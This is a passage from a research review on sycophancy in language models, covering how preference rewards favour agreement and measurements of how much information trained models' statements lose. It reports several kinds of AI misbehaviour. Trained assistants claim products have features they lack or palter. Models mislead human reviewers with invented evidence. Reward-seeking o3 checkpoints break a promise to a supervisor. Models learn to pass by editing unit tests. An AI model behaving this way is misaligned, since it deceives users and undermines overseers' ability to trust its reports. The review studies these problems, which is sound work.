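Under light training pressure, agreement rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the *mean reward gap* and trace it back to the raters. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, can't create a gap. Only mixed pairs can, so the relevant measure of the raters' bias is

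B = average of log [P(rater prefers the agreeing answer) / P(rater prefers the correcting answer)]

taken over pairs with one answer of each kind. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, B equals the mean reward gap. A positive B doesn't mean that raters lean toward one side of a debate. It can be positive both for users who believe a claim and for users who deny it, because it measures a preference for whichever side the user has taken.

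Real choices won't fit the formula perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward still favours agreement if B exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the choices, and all the choice probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, B must exceed 0.22. Raters who chose the agreeing answer 56% of the time in every mixed pair would meet that condition.

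B depends on how badly agreement loses as well as how often it wins. Suppose raters prefer 90% of the agreeing answers to a correction 60% of the time, but find the other 10% so fawning that they prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons, yet B is −0.09, so very light training would reduce agreement slightly. Once β passes about 0.1, however, training increases agreement, because it removes the fawning answers and promotes the mildly agreeable ones. Shapira and colleagues construct an example of the reverse, in which agreement falls under heavy enough training because a few corrections earn exceptionally high rewards. The direction of the change under light training therefore doesn't reliably predict the direction under heavy training.

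### What public reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models.

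The reward models favoured correcting the user's misconception on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40% they gave a higher average reward to answers that agreed with it. This share was similar for reward models with 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, so greater size didn't help within that range, though commercial developers often use much larger ones.

The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They used *best-of-N* selection, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. The effect of this selection also has an exact formula. If U is the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, selection changes the average of any feature by N times its covariance with U^(N−1), so a larger N puts more weight on the highest scores. As N grew, answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement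 and less sycophantic on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

The selection test is partly circular, since the same reward model both measured the tilt and picked the answers. It does show that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another model's. For the estimate of 30 to 40%, the model was instructed to support the user in one system prompt and to put accuracy first in another. The two sets of answers may therefore differ in warmth or confidence as well as in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for those differences.

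### An illustration of how information fades

The invented model from earlier can illustrate how much a user loses. It starts out answering "yes" to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Suppose users ask it to confirm claims they believe, half of which are true. Raters give "yes" the same bonus whether or not the claim is true, and the result depends only on that bonus multiplied by β.

| Bonus × β | Yes to true claims | Yes to false claims | Claim is true after a yes | Claim is false after a no | Share of answers that are no | Mutual information |
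|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 99% | 45% | 69% | 97% | 28% | 0.31 bits |
| 4 | 99.8% | 86% | 54% | 99% | 7% | 0.07 bits |

In the last row, a yes is almost uninformative, raising the user's estimate that the claim is true only from 50% to 54%. A no is more reliable than it was before training, because the bonus nearly eliminates mistaken rejections of true claims while some correct rejections of false ones remain. But the user now hears a no only 7% of the time. Similarly, in Crawford and Sobel's model, warnings about the worst plans are the last to disappear.

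Here, though, information fades gradually, with no cut-off like theirs at b = 1/4. The answers' usefulness to an individual user can still have a cut-off. The cautious user from earlier, whose threshold is 75%, gets no value from these answers once the bonus times β passes about 1.5, even though the answers still carry 0.39 bits at that point.

### How strongly people reward agreement

The practical effect depends on the size of the bonus. The usual argument that it is large goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), who found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that sycophancy was common in five AI assistants of the time. They also analysed human comparisons of answers and found, as Shapira and colleagues recount, that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

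Some of that preference may be harmless, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated warranted agreement from unwarranted. They used a language model to place answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to label the validity of the users' claims. In a check against people, this grader matched the majority judgement on 92% of items. They applied it to three sets of human comparisons:

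- *HH-RLHF*, in which paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request.
- *Chatbot Arena*, in which members of the public compare answers to their own questions.
- *Community Alignment*, which samples annotators from five countries in order to study differences in values.

Each margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

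| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin on valid factual claims | Margin on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

These figures can be roughly converted to the scale of the illustration. When the two answers in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won by odds of about 1.4 to 1, equivalent to a bonus of about 0.35. With β = 1, that bonus would lower the information in the illustration only from 0.53 bits to 0.52. Lowering it to 0.31 bits would require a β between 5 and 6, or about 20 with the Community Alignment raters. The conversion gives an order of magnitude at best, because it treats agreeableness as the only difference between answers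 and counts small differences in agreeableness the same as large ones. It suggests that average human preferences make a model's answers much less informative only if training optimizes for those preferences very strongly.

A bonus for agreement destroys information when the claim is false, and averages can hide these cases. If raters rewarded a yes only when the claim was true, with the bonus times β equal to 2, the information in the illustration would rise to 0.70 bits. HH-RLHF comes closer to this than Chatbot Arena, whose voters preferred validation most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that were invalid. Those voters had also written the prompts, which Shapira and colleagues conjectured makes training more sycophantic. The result fits that conjecture, although the datasets differ in many other ways. Even if comparisons mostly reward warranted agreement, a reward model that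 can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may learn a general link between agreement and reward, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out.

They trained models on the verdicts of an AI judge, not on these human comparisons. They picked 20 admirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write grading instructions for each. Their prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with instructions that emphasised the value and another with instructions that favoured its opposite.

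After 10 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 points after 1,000, when it was positive for all 20 values. This is direct evidence that further optimisation amplifies a bias in the judge's preferences. The effect was still modest, at 39.9% against 36.9%, and the researchers had chosen the values because they expected them to increase inappropriate agreement. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference was positive for some and negative for others.

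### How users rate a more independent model

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied a setting in which a user talks to one model and rates it afterwards, rather than comparing two answers side by side. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to adopt one of three personas, or gave it none as a baseline. The "objective" persona was to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. On general-knowledge questions that mentioned no user opinion, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%. But when a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the objective persona ended with 82% of its answers correct, the baseline with 60%, the mildly sycophantic persona with 45% and the strongly sycophantic one with 9%.

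Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four. The objective persona averaged 3.7 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic one. The objective persona also scored lower than each of the other three on satisfaction, and lower than the baseline on trust. Neither sycophantic persona differed significantly from the baseline on any of these ratings.

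If this pattern holds generally, approval stops rising once a model is about as agreeable as the baseline. Training on such ratings would then counteract attempts to make the model more independent but do little to make it more sycophantic. It would also do little to prevent a drift toward sycophancy, since participants didn't rate the strongly sycophantic persona any lower.

The study can't show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of opinion, where there was often no correct answer. Their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree. Participants may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed, and a more tactful version might have lost less approval.

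### Agreement that comes before preference training

If human preferences fully explained sycophancy, models should show none before training on those preferences. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five open model families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Every family included a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and at least one finished assistant. For two families, they could also test the intermediate stages of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

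The first step was to ask multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". The model's *lead* is the log-odds of its own answer against the suggested one, calculated from the probabilities of the answer letters. The *push* is how much the claim reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

This distinction explains some of the disagreement in earlier research. Suppose the claim has a push of 2 in both a base model and the assistant built from it. If the base model's lead is 1.5 and the assistant's is 6, only the base model changes its answer. The assistant looks less sycophantic even though the claim influences it just as much. Yao and colleagues found that later training multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, usually with only small changes in accuracy. A large lead protects wrong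 answers from correction as well as right answers from bad suggestions.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models and the finished models trained from them also ranked the sources of claims in nearly the same order, agreeing in 196 of 200 comparisons. For instance, a professor had more influence than a stranger described as usually wrong. Part of this influence has little to do with deference, since merely mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing B.

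Personalisation may increase agreement through the same tendency to use whatever is in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21 for GPT-4o Mini. The models were not trained between the two conditions, so changing the training reward might not be enough to remove this effect.

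Yao and colleagues found that backing down in conversation has a different origin, the training that comes after the base model. After the model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers, and almost always kept the ones they were most sure of. Finished assistants gave up more than half of the answers they were unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of the one-fifth of answers they were most sure of. Every version with any later training backed down more often than its base model at each level of certainty.

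Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", with X a wrong option, the later versions switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Every OLMo-2 version after the base stage switched on all of its most firmly held answers. If such a model accepts correct suggestions just as readily, its agreement carries no information. By contrast, the finished Qwen2.5 model switched on nearly all its loosely held answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, so a user could still learn something from whether it switched.

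In these results, preference training did not consistently make models back down more. In the Tülu-3 family, the model backed down most after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO, which came next, reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, backing down increased at every stage. Both patterns are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which allows preference training to increase or decrease agreement depending on the reward. But they contradict the simpler explanation that models learn to agree only once they are trained on comparisons. The examples used in supervised fine-tuning may already teach models to agree, but Yao and colleagues couldn't identify which component was responsible. They also measured only single-letter answers from fairly small models that don't reason before answering.

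Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 recent models on 20 personal choices with no correct answer, such as what to name a cat. Opening with a statement such as "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement in 105 of the models, and by 24 percentage points on average across all 106. In four open training pipelines, the effect of such a statement grew after the base stage. In the larger OLMo 3.1 model, it rose from 19 to 42 points during DPO.

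Newer models look more independent when the user seeks agreement on a cat's name by asking, "Luna is the better choice, right?" GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often with this wording than with a neutral question, but 48 points more often when the user claimed to have settled on the name. The apparent resistance also shrank or vanished in many models when the question named both options. A model can therefore pass a sycophancy test with one familiar phrasing and still defer to the same preference worded differently. Since neither cat name is right, the experiment measures agreement but not how much true information users lose.

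### Whether training teaches models to side with the grader

All the work so far treats agreement as a habit that training strengthens or weakens. Training could also teach a model a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. The grader in their experiments is an automated program that scores code, so they studied a counterpart of pandering to human raters.

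When users and the grader want the same thing, a model that serves users behaves the same as one that serves the grader. To distinguish the two, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded one style of Python code and users who preferred another, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The styles were equally correct, so if each copy used the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was favoring the grader over users. The researchers repeated the test with other authorities in place of users, including OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

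Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, how much the versions favored one over the other changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at learning from the documents.

The researchers then tested a conflict between honesty and success. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished.

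| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. Its honesty could improve greatly, but that depended on what it believed about the grader. The result comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the researchers had to refine the documents extensively before the method worked reliably. A separate test supports their interpretation. It used models that another group had rewarded for passing unit tests and that had learned to cheat by editing those tests. These models followed the grader's supposed preferences more than the original models did. The difference between the two copies rose from 33 to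 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

A model that follows its beliefs about the grader is harder to interpret than one with a fixed bonus for agreement. In the illustration, a user who knows the bonus can work out exactly how much evidence a yes provides. Without a fixed bonus, the model's answer could change if its beliefs about the grader changed, even though the facts and the user's wording stayed the same, so the user would need to know those beliefs. Højmark and colleagues didn't test human raters, whose tastes vary more than a program's criteria and so give training a less consistent target.

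## How much information trained models' statements lose

A model that agrees with users only when they are right is both agreeable and informative, so agreement rates don't show how much information users lose. To measure that loss, researchers have to control the information the model has and compare it with its statements to users, both before and after training. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with an online shopping assistant. Its title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that disregards the truth.

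### A shopping assistant that knows the answer

In each scenario, a customer compares three products and sees only their prices, while the assistant also sees a list of features. The customer asks which products have a feature they need, such as a HEPA filter in a vacuum cleaner. The researchers wrote three versions of each scenario, in which the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or had no information either way. They chose the cheapest product because customers are happiest to hear that it has what they want, so honesty and customer satisfaction conflict most for that product.

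A second language model then classified each reply's claim about the feature. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

| What the list showed | Before: "has it" | Before: "not specified" | Before: "lacks it" | After: "has it" | After: "not specified" | After: "lacks it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 8.8% | 3.7% | 97.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
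| Not specified | 20.9% | 62.3% | 16.8% | 84.5% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 26.3% | 61.9% | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |

Before training, when a product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed it had the feature 12% of the time. After training, it did so 68% of the time. Liang and colleagues measured the association between the assistant's claims and the facts using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). V fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

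### The loss in bits

Unlike Cramér's V, the matrix can be used to calculate how far a shopper should believe a claim. The calculations below use Liang and colleagues' figures but are not theirs. They assume the three cases are equally likely, as in the experiment, so the shopper starts with log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty.

Mutual information equals the uncertainty about which claim the assistant will make, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the state:

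information = H(claim) − average H(claim, given the state), where H = −Σ p log₂ p

After training, the assistant claims "has it" in (97.8 + 84.5 + 67.9)/3 = 83.4% of answers. It claims "not specified" in 5.7% and "lacks it" in 10.9%. Putting these shares into the formula for H gives 0.802 bits. The three rows of the matrix have uncertainties of 0.174, 0.770 and 1.135 bits, which average 0.693. The same steps give the figures before training.

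| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the claim | 1.568 bits | 0.802 bits |
| Average uncertainty about the claim, given the state | 1.094 bits | 0.693 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.474 bits | 0.109 bits |

Training therefore removed 77% of the information. In the older Llama-2-7b, which Liang and colleagues also tested, information fell by a similar share, from 0.26 bits to 0.07. The loss looks smaller when measured by Cramér's V, which only about halves, because information in this range is roughly proportional to the square of V.

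Almost all of the damage is to the good news:

| Claim | Share of answers, before | Share of answers, after | Chance the claim is right, before | Chance the claim is right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Has it" | 40% | 83% | 73% | 39% |
| "Not specified" | 32% | 6% | 64% | 57% |
| "Lacks it" | 27% | 11% | 75% | 79% |

After training, hearing "it has the feature" raises a shopper's belief that the product has it only from 33% to 39%. The answer "it lacks the feature" is slightly more reliable than before training. It makes up only 11% of answers but provides 70% of the remaining information.

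This is the pattern in the earlier example of raters who give "yes" the same bonus whether or not it is true. A flat bonus also fits the numbers well. If training had multiplied the odds of "has it" by 17 in all three cases, the assistant would have made that claim 99%, 82% and 69% of the time, and the actual figures were 98%, 84.5% and 68%. For the odds to rise 17-fold, the bonus times β must be about 2.8. The earlier human comparisons implied a bonus of about 0.35 for agreeable answers. If the bonus for good news was no larger, β would have to be about 8, so either the training was strong or the preference for good news was unusually strong.

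### What the shopper can still use

Suppose a shopper wants the cheapest product only if it is at least 50% likely to have the feature, and treats an undocumented feature as missing. Without advice, this shopper never buys the product and is right two times in three. Following the original assistant's advice, the shopper would be right 85% of the time. After training, even a statement that the product has the feature is true only 39% of the time, so a shopper who knows this ignores the assistant, and its decision value is zero. A shopper who still believes the assistant is right only 48% of the time, which is worse than with no advice.

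The assistant still helps a bargain hunter who would gain three times as much from a good purchase as they would lose on a bad one. This shopper would buy the product without advice, so the remaining warnings are useful. If a loss counts as 1, the assistant's decision value to this shopper falls from 0.43 to 0.14, while a fully honest assistant's would be 0.67.

For favourable claims, these results somewhat favour the silence view. They fit the persuasion view poorly if most shoppers have a 50% threshold. A committed speaker would tell such shoppers "has it" about every product with the feature and half of those without it, making the claim 50% reliable. The trained assistant made the claim for 76% of the products without the feature. Calvano and colleagues' objection to the persuasion view predicts this kind of overshoot. But the experiment can't show where repeated training would end, because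 evaluators never learned of the exaggeration and then rated a new version. To reduce the incentive to mislead, Liang and colleagues propose hindsight feedback, in which evaluators see simulated outcomes before rating the advice.

The figure of 0.11 bits is also a minimum for the full replies, because the classification ignores their wording. In one scenario about vacuum cleaners, the original assistant named the two vacuums with HEPA filters. The trained assistant recommended a cheaper one whose listing didn't specify the filter, saying it "may meet your requirement". A reader who noticed the "may" would recover some of the lost information.

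### Claims that stop following beliefs

A model might make more false claims because training has confused it about the facts. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether the product had the feature and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, p. They then compared p with the claim the model had made to the customer, y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their *Bullshit Index* is

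BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. Like mutual information, the index treats a consistent liar as informative. A model that always claimed the opposite of its belief would score near 0, and a listener who knew this could reverse every claim.

The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model still largely tracked the truth internally but became less committed to reporting it. This matters because the economic models assume a speaker who knows the state. If training had damaged the model's knowledge, listeners would have lost information for a reason unrelated to approval.

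The measure of belief is crude, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a single word may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. Their question also offered only "yes" and "no", so the model had to guess when a feature wasn't on the list.

The reported indexes for two larger models are very high, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but they are harder to interpret. In the scenarios used for these models, a product always had a drawback, and the test was whether the model disclosed it. Since the statement about the drawback was always true, the models' beliefs may have varied little, and a correlation will be weak when one of the variables hardly changes. A high index in these scenarios therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models were indifferent to the truth.

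Some of the harm came from *paltering*, which means using true statements to give a misleading impression, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risk. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each misleading technique reduced the value of evaluators' decisions. The estimated harm from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 after RLHF, while the harm from unverified claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. These estimates are less certain than the matrix because a language model identified the paltering, and people asked to do the same barely agreed with one another.

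The increases were also much smaller outside the shopping scenarios. Paltering became 57.8% more frequent in those scenarios, but only 7.9% more frequent in a broader set of 100 assistant roles and 4.1% on political questions. The 77% loss of information comes from two small, older models in one setting where good news is always welcome, so other uses of RLHF may cause a much smaller loss.

### Approval that rises without correctness

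In an earlier experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges throughout the main tests. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the judges had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and the judges had ten minutes to test it.

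For the question task, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one that used general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved, before → after |
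|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so a reader who ignored the arguments and relied on the model's known accuracy would have lost almost nothing. But the arguments became less informative. Before training, a wrong answer often came with an argument that contradicted itself or used irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing, so reviewers found it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

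Programs changed in a similar way. One incorrect program from the trained model passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet its clearer structure let the reviewer find the mistake.

To check that the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and reviewers' approval of wrong outputs rose much less than in the original training. Overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question task, the true reward didn't improve the arguments, and reviewers often remained unsure. Reinforcement learning itself therefore doesn't explain the misleading outputs. The comparison also shows that a more accurate model can get less approval than a more persuasive one.

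With the task-specific reward, reviewers did worse than chance. That can't happen to the rational, informed listener in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, so the result is closer to Lang and colleagues' deceptive inflation. The result supports the persuasion view's claim that training shapes evidence to win approval, but not its assumption about listeners.

### Competing for an audience

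Losses were much smaller in *Moloch's Bargain*, where El and Zou (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to win over customers, voters or social media users. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the winning messages and, in the version shown below, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Another language model then checked the models' messages for false or misleading content.

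| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The headline 188.6% increase in disinformation refers to a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter. After training, the checker still found no misrepresentation in more than 97% of sales pitches, so a listener could rely on their factual claims almost as much as before.

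The checker may have missed some of the loss, since a pitch can mislead by omission. The audience was also mostly simulated, although people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 56% of 925 comparisons. Of the experiments with an approval reward, this one most strongly supports the view that communication stays informative. But El and Zou trained for only one pass through the data, and every account of how information fades predicts a small loss under light training.

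### Errors that come with warmth

Models can also lose accuracy when their training does not reward approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, asked GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

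The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 when they expressed sadness. Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Much like the shopping assistant, they seem to have kept what they knew but reported it less reliably.

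A modest rise in errors can remove a lot of information. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions where "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct, and it is wrong 20% of the time whichever is correct. Each answer provides 0.28 bits of information. If the error rate rises by 7.4 points, to 27.4%, each answer provides only 0.15 bits, a loss of almost half.

Retraining alone is unlikely to have caused the errors. In a control experiment, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. But the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training.

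This experiment doesn't favour any of the three views, because the models imitated examples and had no reward to pursue. But it weakens their shared assumption that a speaker distorts the truth because distortion is rewarded. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) give further reason to doubt that assumption in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy tests on saved versions of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, making nine comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, the final stage, which used verifiable rewards, raised the rate at which the model echoed users' opinions from 82% to 93.5%, a larger effect than preference training had.

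These results don't contradict the shopping experiment, since training explicitly for satisfaction is a stronger intervention than an ordinary mixture of preference data.

### Measurements on newer models

No one appears to have repeated the shopping experiment on a leading model from 2026, and the available tests mostly don't measure how much information a model's statements carry. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. The audit measures unprompted, excessive praise, agreement or contrition. These scores can't be converted into bits because they don't record how often the model's claims matched the facts.

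In mathematics, it is clearer whether a statement is true. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked models to prove false statements, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, produced a supposed proof 29% of the time. Suppose a user submits equal numbers of true and false statements and can't check the proofs. Even if GPT-5 offered a proof of every true statement, receiving one would raise the chance that the statement was true from 50% to only 78%.

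Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested more recent models in long arguments. A language model played a confident but mistaken user and raised a new objection to each answer for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's false claim or stereotype as true.

| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
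|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include some cases (2% to 8%) in which the model's first answer did not state the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, though a person who checked 100 turns agreed with 88% of its verdicts.

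When models gave in, their written reasoning, where available, still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the cases the researchers analysed. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. This resembles the gap between belief and claim in the shopping assistant, but the evidence comes from much stronger models and doesn't rely on the probability of a single word.

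The test can't measure how much information the final answers carried, because the simulated user was always wrong. The first answers were more clearly useful, since all four models started with the correct position on at least 92% of the factual questions. On these questions, the informative view fits the start of the conversation, but the silence view may fit the end if the models agree with users whether they are right or wrong.

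## Whether listeners correct for flattery

How much harm an inflated answer does depends on whether the listener corrects for it. The silence and persuasion views assume a listener who knows how the model behaves and discounts its praise. That listener isn't fooled, but learns little. A listener who takes the praise at face value can end up worse off than with no advice, as would happen to a shopper who believed the trained shopping assistant.

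### Examples that fit the user's guess

A listener can be misled without any wishful thinking. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses a user who reasons perfectly but is mistaken about where the chatbot's examples come from. The user has several hypotheses, picks one with probability proportional to how likely it seems, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would draw its next example from the real world, and the user's beliefs would approach the truth as examples accumulated. A sycophantic chatbot instead produces an example that the user's hypothesis predicts, and the user treats it as independent evidence.

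Let p(h) be the user's belief in hypothesis h, and p(d | h) the probability of example d if h is true. Bayes' rule gives

new belief in h = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses and equals the probability the user assigns to seeing d. It is also the actual probability that the sycophantic chatbot produces d, because the user names h′ with probability p(h′) and the chatbot then draws from p(d | h′). When we average the new belief over all possible examples, the sum cancels and leaves p(h). The average belief of many such users therefore stays the same, however many examples they see.

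Individual users do change their beliefs. Suppose 100 people each think a plan is 70% likely to be sound, and each keeps repeating the opinion they gave first. About 70 say it is sound, see evidence typical of sound plans, and become nearly certain that it is. The other 30 become nearly certain that it is unsound. The split would be the same whether or not the plan was sound, so their certainty is not evidence either way.

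Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, using a version of a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule behind them, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.1 then supplied two more triples, and participants gave a new guess and rating after each. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. The triple 8, 10, 12 fits both this rule and the guess "increases by two", whereas 2, 8, 14 fits only the true rule and so proves that guess wrong.

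| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even triples | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on choosing triples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about the triples, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The chatbot with no special instructions did about as badly as the one told to confirm guesses, even though every triple from the confirming chatbot was a true example of the rule.

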